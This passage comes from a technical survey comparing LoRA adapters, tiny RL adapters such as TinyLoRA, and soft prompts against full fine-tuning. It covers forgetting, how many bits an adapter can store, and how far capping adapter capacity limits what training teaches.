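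These experiments may overstate how far adapters fall behind full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues searched for good learning rates, but in the 20-billion-token runs they used the same rate for both methods on code, and a rate only four times higher for the adapters on mathematics. If the tenfold rule holds for runs this long, the adapters were undertrained. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which kept widening with more data, and higher-rank adapters mostly still did better than lower-rank ones.

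The study also examined how full fine-tuning changes the weights. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size, to count how many pieces make up most of the change. After training on only 250 million tokens of code, explaining 90% of the variance took 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical adapter has. This seems to contradict findings that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, but those came mainly from easy classification tasks. A high-rank change also doesn't prove that the task needs one, because full fine-tuning is not constrained to find a low-rank solution even if one exists.

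Even within a single training run, capping an adapter's rank can reduce the gains on some skills more than on others. Biderman's group fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of 326,000 examples covering conversation, mathematics, code and other subjects. On an 80-question conversation test, rank 16 did as well as full fine-tuning. On the GSM8K math test, rank 16 reached at best 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning, which amounts to 75% of full fine-tuning's gain. A developer who ran only the conversation test would have missed this difference.

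At least one result goes in the other direction. *LLiMba* (2026) describes adapting a model with 3 billion weights to Sardinian on a single GPU. All three adapters beat full fine-tuning in every translation direction into Sardinian. The best had rank 256 and divided $\alpha$ by $\sqrt r$ instead of $r$, which made its scaling factor sixteen times larger. Another design with the same rank did slightly worse than a plain rank-64 adapter in most directions. The full fine-tuning run may have gone badly, so this doesn't show that a new language needs little capacity, and the benefit from the higher rank suggests the opposite.

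### Equal scores can hide different changes

Adapters usually harm a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does. Biderman and colleagues measured this loss with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with a rank-256 adapter. After training on the mathematical web pages, which contain a lot of ordinary English, the two methods scored almost the same.

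*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods had brought RoBERTa models to equivalent accuracy, which suggests that adapters don't forget less simply because they learn less. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the main directions of each original weight matrix, meaning the directions of its largest rank-1 pieces. Adapters added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the original ones. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256 and had disappeared at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics.

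Intruder dimensions appear to increase forgetting without improving task accuracy much. When Shuttleworth's group varied the learning rate, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97), but their test accuracy was not significantly different. The group then shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix of a rank-256 mathematics model to 30% of its size. Forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit did not come merely from making the weights smaller.

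With a high learning rate, adapters could forget more than full fine-tuning. They also forgot more when the group trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The adapters matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but the models then lost earlier skills faster, and the lowest ranks did worst. This matters for outer optimization, which may retune a system many times, because lower capacity in each round led to more forgetting overall in this experiment.

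### How many bits an adapter can hold

Comparing the information in the training data with the amount the adapter can store is a more general way to predict when limiting the adapter's capacity will hurt performance. Each trained parameter may occupy 16 bits in a file, but training cannot use all of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained models on invented biographies whose names, birth dates, employers and other details contained a known amount of information. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored.

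Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can assign high probability to such a training sequence only by storing it, so the improvement in its predictions measures the number of bits stored. As they added data, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure is not universal, since a similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

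Both higher figures come from models in which all parameters were trained. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-sequence test to adapters on frozen models in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5, and those values were still rising when training stopped. Placement mattered here too, with an MLP adapter storing 3.06 bits per parameter and an attention adapter of nearly equal size storing 2.03. Limited storage may therefore partly explain why attention-only adapters do badly.

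As a rule of thumb, Thinking Machines Lab assumes that training data contains about 1 bit of information per token, a typical loss on a language model's first pass through a text. An adapter that stores 2 bits per parameter therefore reaches its capacity at about two training tokens per adapter parameter. The table applies this rule to Llama-3.1-8B with every layer adapted.

| Rank | Trained parameters | Tokens needed to fill the adapter |
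|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 5.5 million |
| 4 | 11 million | 22 million |
| 8 | 22 million | 44 million |
| 16 | 44 million | 88 million |
| 64 | 175 million | 350 million |
| 256 | 700 million | 1.4 billion |

The estimate has errors in both directions. Memorizing every token takes more capacity than learning the patterns that help on new cases, so real tasks should need less than the table suggests. But adapters reach 2 bits per parameter only after many passes through the data, and most fine-tuning stops much earlier.

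The rule fits experiments fairly well. Baseten (2025) trained a model to write clinical notes from up to 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, or about 30 million tokens. At that size, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above kept up. The table puts the boundary in the same place for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), adapters had to memorize documents and answer questions without looking at them, and the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled. This is what we would expect if each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, though the largest collection had only 99 documents.

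The rule can also be checked against Biderman's results, because Llama-2-7B has adapters of about the same size as those in the table. Adapters did much worse than full fine-tuning on twenty billion tokens, which is about fourteen times what even a rank-256 adapter can hold by this rule. The 103 million tokens of worked maths answers slightly exceed the limit for rank 16 but fit easily into rank 64, which kept 96% of the gain. The exception is code. The 73 million tokens of programming instructions should also fit easily into rank 64, yet rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes, by which point full fine-tuning had reached 47.0%. Some tasks evidently need a high rank for reasons other than storage.

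### Where a cap is cheap

Supervised tuning on a bounded task usually needs little adapter capacity. Suppose the company with the archive pipeline collects 10,000 good drafts of 300 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. These would fit into a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model. Because low ranks have performed poorly on code, a cautious developer might choose rank 16 or 32 and expect to lose a few percent of the gain.

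If the company instead wanted the model to memorize the archive, 100,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each would total 200 million tokens, more than twice what a rank-16 adapter can hold. A search engine makes most of that memorization unnecessary by supplying documents when the model needs them. Search can't replace training in the same way when a model has to learn a new field from billions of tokens, and there even a rank-256 adapter kept only 39% of the gain in mathematics. A cap on outer optimization would have to exclude that kind of training and treat it as part of building the underlying model.

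Even a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 5.5 million bits, a thousand times as many as a 300-token instruction. Supervised fine-tuning needs that capacity because the model has to learn to reproduce every token in the examples. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each attempt, and Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in that setting.

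## Reinforcement learning with very small adapters

Thinking Machines Lab had expected very small adapters to be enough for reinforcement learning, because the model writes the text itself and the only outside information in each rollout is whether the answer was right.

### One bit per rollout

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. In the lab's experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards for the whole run contained at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters and can hold more than fifteen times that much.

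A short derivation shows why the length of an attempt makes no difference. For an attempt $\tau$, the simplest policy-gradient update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$G=\mathrm{Adv}\cdot S,\qquad S=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

$S$ is the direction in weight space that makes this attempt more likely. The advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$, is a single number that sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. The direction depends on the model and on the text it happened to write, but not on the rule that decides which answers are correct. If $R$ is that unknown rule, the update can reveal something about $R$ only through the advantage:

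$$I(G;R)\le I(\mathrm{Adv};R\mid S)\le H(\mathrm{Adv}),$$

where every term also takes the training so far as given. Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a quantity. If the advantage has $B$ distinguishable values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$, whether the attempt is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

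This is only an upper limit. For example, a model that never solves a problem gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from it. The limit also applies only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that learned to predict its environment as well as its reward could extract much more information from each attempt.

By this count, even a large training run fits into a small adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. At one bit per attempt, that is 5.3 million bits, about as many as a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model can hold. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but did not test this.

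The lab's own tests were smaller. The first trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH. The lab avoided Qwen models for this test because their pretraining included data chosen to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning appeared to reach the same peak accuracy when each used its best learning rate, though the runs were noisy. The second test trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 harder problems, limiting each attempt to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks almost coincided, both on DeepMath and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In both cases the models began to write longer solutions, backtrack and check their own work.

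Most of the gain from a finished update also seems to come from a simple part of it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to isolate that part by keeping only the largest rank-1 piece of the change to each matrix and scaling it up to the size of the whole change. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), earlier work found that a model with only these pieces reasons almost as well as the fully tuned one. This supports low-capacity tuning less strongly than the rank-1 training runs do, because unrestricted training had already found the right pieces.

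A rank-1 adapter keeps about 100% of the gain in these mathematics experiments. But it barely restricts what reinforcement learning can teach, because it can store many times more information than the rewards supply. The adapter's capacity would have to be far smaller to really restrict the run.

### Objections to the estimate

The one-bit figure started an argument among researchers on Twitter. In *sft v rl*, jeffhernandez1995 (2025) summarized the objections and answered them with proofs about a toy task. In that task, the model writes a string of symbols and gets a reward only if the last symbol matches a hidden answer.

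Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether the gradient carries more information than the reward, since it contains a separate term for every token. In the toy task it doesn't, because the model determines all those terms before the reward arrives, and multiplying them by the reward adds only the information in the reward.

Rishabh Agarwal objected that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. A single rare success does carry more than one bit, but the one-bit limit applies to the average over all attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the success carries about 10 bits and each of the 999 failures carries almost none, so the average is 0.011 bits per attempt.

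Grouping the attempts by problem lowers the limit further when each problem has only one correct answer. After $K$ attempts at a problem, the rewards can show only which answer was right or that none was, so there are at most $K+1$ outcomes, or $\log_2(K+1)$ bits. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, so one group for each of the 10,000 problems would supply about 50,000 bits instead of 320,000.

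Susan Zhang pointed out that the one-bit limit comes from a design choice, giving only one reward at the end. jeffhernandez1995 agrees and notes that the limit rises to $T$ bits if each of $T$ tokens gets a separate right-or-wrong reward. In the archive pipeline, grading the search, the draft and the check separately would triple the limit for each rollout. A developer who uses these more detailed rewards can't rely on the one-bit estimate to justify a tiny adapter.

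Ahmad Beirami questioned how much information supervised examples provide. If random attempts succeed with probability $\alpha$, a correct example supplies $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits about what counts as success, regardless of its length. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that is about 10 bits. The gap in useful information between supervised examples and rewards may therefore be much smaller than token counts suggest.

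To compare supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, Tan and colleagues used each method to train the same kind of rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or slightly more. After subtracting the amount measured in control adapters, they found that supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and GRPO about 57.

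The 57 bits show a limit to the one-bit argument. The model already gave the right sum in most attempts, and rewarding an attempt strengthens the whole answer. The reward therefore restricts what a model can learn about answers it doesn't produce, but training can still store answers it produces often. In another test, the group planted random two-digit codes among the training questions. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in them, and GRPO stored none. Even for a code that appeared 64 times, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right.

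Counting bits also can't show that a small adapter can express the required change. An adapter with room for 320,000 bits may still be unable to produce the right behaviour with a rank-1 change to each matrix. The evidence that it can is the matching learning curves, which come from mathematics tasks.

### From LoRA to a single number

Even at rank 1, the size of an ordinary LoRA adapter depends on the width of the matrix. LoRA-XS, a smaller variant, removes that dependence. It starts by splitting the frozen matrix $W$ into rank-1 pieces and keeping the $r$ largest, which gives $W\approx U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input patterns to which the matrix responds most strongly. The columns of $U$ are the corresponding output patterns, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small matrix $R$, with $r$ rows and $r$ columns, between them:

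$$W'=W+U\Sigma R V^\top.$$

With $r=2$, $R$ has four entries. They can remix the two strongest patterns in the matrix but can't add a new one.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. They replaced $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trained only the weights $v_i$ in that sum:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

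If $u=1$, the single number $v_1$ sets how strongly one fixed, random mix of the main patterns affects the matrix.

Several matrices can also share the same trained vector $v$. With $n$ layers, $m$ adapted matrices per layer, $u$ numbers in each vector and $n_{\text{tie}}$ matrices sharing each vector, the total number of trained parameters is $nmu/n_{\text{tie}}$. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 matrices, so training one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. Sharing each number among about fifteen matrices reduces the total to 13, and sharing one number among all the matrices reduces it to one.

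Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 208 bits, about as many as 12 prompt tokens. The directions are fixed before tuning starts, as in the random-subspace experiments, so these 13 numbers and a random seed describe the whole update. Short descriptions help limit overfitting, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses low-rank adapters to derive bounds on it.

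How the trained numbers are allocated matters even at this scale. Keeping two patterns per matrix worked better than keeping one, but keeping more than two hurt performance, perhaps because a few trained numbers are harder to optimize when each affects more directions. For a fixed total, giving each matrix its own single number worked better than having many matrices share a longer vector. When matrices had to share, grouping them by similar depth in the network worked better than grouping them by type.

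### Thirteen parameters

For the first experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO with four attempts per problem, went through the problems three times, and rewarded only exact matches with the correct answer. This produced 90,000 rollouts, whose rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits. An adapter with 13 parameters can store only 208 bits, so its capacity tightly limited what it could learn. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size, with three random seeds, and used the best rate.

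| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same scores, and worked best with at least a million parameters. The proposed explanation is that rewards separate useful information from noise. Over many attempts, the features that help the model reach correct answers correlate with high rewards, while incidental choices of wording average out. Supervised examples don't come with rewards, so the model has to fit their wording as well as their reasoning, and 13 parameters are too few to fit both.

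Beren (2026) gives a similar account in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which he calls speculative. He suggests that supervised training supplies far more bits than a reward does, but most of them help to predict incidental tokens, while the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task. As evidence, he notes that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts generally works less well than reinforcement learning, though the text is the same.

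The TinyLoRA experiment can't confirm this explanation, because its supervised runs used answers that the model hadn't written. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs therefore differed in both the kind of feedback and the source of the text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Testing this at 13 parameters would show how much of the eight-point difference comes from the reward.

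### How much of the gain survives

A second set of runs used harder problems and provides better evidence of how much a cap reduces performance. The group trained three Qwen models on 8,523 problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics questions, from GSM8K to competition papers. The table gives the average score on the six sets and the share of the gain calculated from that average.

| Model | Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the gain |
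|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 504 | 46.1 | 88% |
| | 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% |
| | All | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| | All | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | All | 59.5 | 100% |

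With one trained number per matrix, the 7-billion-weight instruction model keeps 87% of its gain, while the mathematics model keeps only 29%. The mathematics model still loses a fifth of its gain with a hundred thousand parameters. Its full gain was also the largest, at 22 points compared with about 15 for the other two models.

Averages hide differences between the tests. For the instruction model, 13 parameters kept all of the small gain on GSM8K but only 11% of the gain on Minerva Math, where 196 parameters kept 88%. On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics model solved 13.3% of the problems before tuning, 30.0% with 100,352 parameters and 40.0% after full fine-tuning, so the adapter kept about 63% of the gain. But the test has only 30 problems, so these scores amount to 4, 9 and 12 correct answers, and any single score is weak evidence. The model solved 5 problems with 6,272 parameters, fewer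 than the 8 it solved with 392.

The shares in the table may also be too high. The scores for the untuned models and for full fine-tuning come from an earlier paper on a training method called SimpleRL-Zoo. The TinyLoRA runs followed that paper's settings, except that their learning rates were chosen by a search at every size. If a similar search would have improved full fine-tuning, the true shares are lower.

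The paper's text also gives the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a starting score of 76% on GSM8K, but the results for the six tests list it at 88.2% and the 3-billion-weight model at 76.0%. The text may use the wrong model's baseline, or the two scores may come from different prompts. If 88.2% is the right baseline, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters raised the score by about 3 points rather than 15, and supervised training with 13 parameters lowered it. If the prompt alone explains the difference, much of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form. The averages over six tests are therefore a better guide than the rise from 76% to 91%.

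Larger models needed fewer parameters to come within 5% of their fully tuned score. In the table, about 15 parameters likewise kept more of the gain in the larger instruction model (66%) than in the smaller one (29%). Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of parameters might be enough to tune models with a trillion weights for many tasks, but this extrapolates very far from models with a few billion.

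Llama models needed to train about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-weight Llama reached 60% on GSM8K and the Qwen model of that size reached 74%. Qwen's pretraining may have included problems like those in GSM8K, in which case the tiny update would mostly bring out an ability the model already had.

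Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, have since repeated TinyLoRA training on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Using between 1 and 256 parameters, they confirmed that it retains most of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models. Both this study and the original cover only mathematics.

They also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores obtained and uses it to choose the next settings to try. With four parameters or fewer, this matched or beat GRPO using about 30% of the training computation. The lead was clearest on Qwen2.5-7B. Bayesian optimization needs only a score for each setting, so it can directly optimize the accuracy of a model that always picks its most probable next token. Used this way, it needed about 2,000 completions on average to pass the accuracy that GRPO reached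 with 101,000. When so few parameters are tuned, an outer optimizer can adjust weights like any other pipeline setting.

### The form of the adapter

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that adding parameters to an adapter can ruin a training run. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. LoRA scored 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which has far more capacity than any of these adapters, scored 77.3%, so capacity alone does not explain the drop.

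The collapse is evidently a failure of optimization. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and schedule at every rank, and they note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Larger batches made the collapse worse. When the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, rank 64 fell to 8.7%, and a second run with a different seed gave almost the same result. With only one pass through the data, larger batches also mean fewer updates, which hurt low ranks too. Rank 8 scored only 20.3% at a batch size of 256.

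Two other designs, DoRA and QuanTA, each reached 84.0% while training under 0.6% as many parameters as the full model has. DoRA separates the length of each column of weights from its direction and applies a low-rank change only to the direction. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, a 2025 comparison by Yin and colleagues, classes DoRA as a structural variant because it changes the adapter itself and not just its starting values. QuanTA builds its change from a chain of small tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions), so it can alter a matrix in many directions with few trained numbers.

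The adapters' advantage over full fine-tuning almost disappears when results are averaged over three seeds. Full fine-tuning averaged 73.2%, DoRA 74.4% and QuanTA 75.1%, with a spread of 8 to 11 points for each. There is firmer evidence that QuanTA works across more settings. At a batch size of 256, it still scored 65.8%, while DoRA fell to 22.5%.

Tian, Li and Wang (2026), in *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also found large differences between designs, but their ranking was different. They compared designs including Parallel Adapter, which adds a narrow branch beside each MLP block, and their own GrowRL, which adds a small attention branch and a small MLP branch to every layer. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems.

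| Model | LoRA | DoRA | Parallel Adapter | GrowRL | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath-Llama-3B | 17.7 | 7.9 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0 | 55.7 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 57.8 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

DoRA came behind LoRA on all five models tested. On FineMath-Llama-3B, LoRA kept at most 51% of the gain from full fine-tuning, a limit that assumes the untuned model solved nothing, while GrowRL came close to full fine-tuning. All the adapters used one default learning rate, so some of the differences may come from that and not from the designs. Still, the table shows that a small adapter can nearly match full fine-tuning in a setting where standard LoRA falls well short.

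A short training budget can also favour higher ranks. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models with at most 1.5 billion weights for less than 24 hours each on a single GPU, comparing ranks 8, 64 and 256. Rank-8 adapters learned little. Rank 256 gave steady gains on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's best adapter also raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.9% to 40.0%. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B became unstable at rank 256 and got worse on MATH500, whereas lower ranks mostly left them unchanged.

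This seems to contradict the success of rank 1, but the runs often had fewer than 300 updates. If training stops early, a low-rank adapter that learns slowly looks the same as one without enough capacity. The GPU also didn't have enough memory for a full fine-tuning run to compare with. The experiment therefore shows that rank affects how quickly and safely a small model learns, but not how much of the gain a low rank would eventually keep.

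### Outside mathematics

Kazakov and Javat also trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 logic puzzles from a collection called Enigmata and tested it on separate ones. Rank-8 LoRA solved 11.8% of them, DoRA 16.6%, full fine-tuning 19.1% and QuanTA 20.6%. LoRA therefore achieved at most 62% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and less if the untuned model could already solve some of the puzzles. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact order is uncertain. Rank-8 LoRA had matched full fine-tuning on the DeepMath problems, so a limit on adapter size that seems harmless in mathematics may hurt performance on other tasks. QuanTA trained 35 million parameters and LoRA 22 million, which suggests that a different kind of adapter may close the gap without being much larger.

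Robot control differs from mathematics in that the model must take a long series of actions that depend on one another. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) applied TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model could already do the tasks, and the aim was to make it carry objects higher. The score counted height only when the robot completed the task. Training used two of ten tabletop tasks.

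With 256 parameters trained by evolutionary search, the robot carried objects 120 to 135 millimetres higher and still succeeded in 92% of attempts on the trained tasks. Putting the word "high" in the instruction had almost no effect. But success on the eight other tasks, which the training score did not cover, fell from 96% to 24%, so training just 256 parameters was enough to disrupt most of them.

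GRPO did less damage with the same number of parameters. It raised the carry height by 65 millimetres on average, but success on the other tasks fell to 54%. Multiplying the finished update by 0.6 brought success back to 93% while keeping about half of the extra height. The size of the update therefore strongly affected the other skills, even with the number of tuned parameters unchanged.

Tcheng and Zhu found that training fewer parameters with GRPO did not reduce the harm to other tasks. Before any scaling, the eight-parameter update barely raised the carry height, yet it reduced success on the other tasks from 96% to 64%. When they scaled each update until success on the other tasks was 90%, the 256-parameter adapter raised the carry height more than twelve times as much as the eight-parameter one.

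## Soft prompts and steering vectors: tuning a few vectors

Soft prompts and steering vectors train a few extra vectors and leave the model's matrices unchanged, whereas even the smallest adapter changes them. A soft prompt is a set of vectors placed in front of the input, and a steering vector is a constant added to the model's internal state.

### Soft prompts

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A written prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. Prompt tuning places extra vectors before the embedded text, and these need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts them to make the right outputs more probable, while the model's weights stay frozen.

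Twenty vectors of width 4,096 contain 81,920 trainable numbers, fewer than a rank-16 adapter on a single matrix of that width. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up about 1.3 million bits, about 250 times as many as a 300-token instruction does.

Prefix tuning trains separate vectors for every layer, not just the input. Twenty vectors in each of 32 layers contain 2.6 million numbers, about as many as a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method for text generation, reported that training only the input vectors significantly reduced performance. The best prefix length was 200 vectors for summarizing articles and 10 for describing tables in words.

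### The effect of model size

Training only the input vectors works much better in large models than in small ones. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) compared it with full fine-tuning on T5 models with 77 million to 11 billion weights. They tested both methods on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, and trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each task.

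Soft prompts did much worse than full fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, they matched a stronger version of full fine-tuning that trained on all eight tasks together, so they kept about 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning, whatever the untuned model would have scored. With soft prompts, the largest model averaged 90.5. An earlier fully fine-tuned T5 of the same size had scored 89.3 with a different training recipe, and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a written prompt, had scored 71.8.

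The largest model also needed the fewest vectors. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1 to 150 vectors, and most models did poorly with one vector and gained little beyond 20. The 11-billion-weight model gave strong results with a single vector of 4,096 numbers. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient tuning methods, that model scored the same with 5 vectors as with 150. This fits the random-subspace and TinyLoRA results, in which larger models tended to need fewer tuned numbers.

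Smaller models sometimes failed completely because of how T5 was pretrained. It learned by filling in gaps in text, so its outputs always began with a special marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but with soft prompts, several mid-sized models never learned to give a valid answer on many of the tasks and scored zero on them. Some further pretraining on ordinary text fixed the problem.

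Soft prompts also did somewhat better on unfamiliar text. Lester and colleagues used both methods to train the largest model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and both scored about 95. On questions about school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. The soft prompt was ahead on four of the six unfamiliar datasets and slightly behind on the other two. This suggests that full fine-tuning had overfitted to its training data.

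### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argued that prefixes have a structural limit that more vectors do not remove. In an attention layer, each position $i$ in the text collects a weighted average of information from the positions $j$, with weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. Suppose that position $i$ gives a share $a_i$ of its attention to a prefix vector $s$. Its remaining weights and its output become

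$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=a_iW_Vs+(1-a_i)t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix and $W_V$ is a frozen matrix. If a word gave 60% of its attention to one token and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half leaves 30% and 20%. The first token still gets one and a half times as much as the second. The prefix has only shrunk the old output and added a vector with a fixed direction. Full fine-tuning could reverse the preference.

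Petrov's group tested the consequences on tiny transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to pick the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it pick the largest first.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A model pretrained on a mixture of ascending sorting, descending sorting, adding one and adding two performed one of the four tasks at random. A prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a ten-vector prefix combined two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. A rank-1 adapter learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix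 with the same number of trained values scored 0%. As with adapters, results depend on where the tuned values are placed as well as how many there are.

The equations describe a single attention layer. In a deeper model, a prefix changes the output of the first layer and can therefore change attention in the second, though Petrov and colleagues argue that it does so less flexibly than full fine-tuning. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes performed badly in modern language models even though they changed attention patterns considerably. They attribute the poor performance instead to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. A long prefix takes attention away from the input, and a short one loses influence as the text grows. If attention were spread evenly, 20 prefix vectors would receive 20% of it next to 80 tokens of text, but 0.25%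 next to 8,000. This would be a serious handicap for models that write long chains of reasoning.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a different limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random from one sequence to the next. Such a network uses a prompt as evidence about the coin's bias. Six trained vectors made it predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 optimally, which no sequence of six real flips achieved. They then used a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Soft prompts failed to make the network predict this coin optimally, while tuning the weights could succeed. The best predictor allows for both biases until it has received some flips, but evidence narrows the network's predictions to a single range of biases.

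Several proofs seem to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable prompt, although it also shows cases where weaker transformers fail. A follow-up from Petrov's group, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), shows that much smaller models can approximate functions this broadly when given a prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights.

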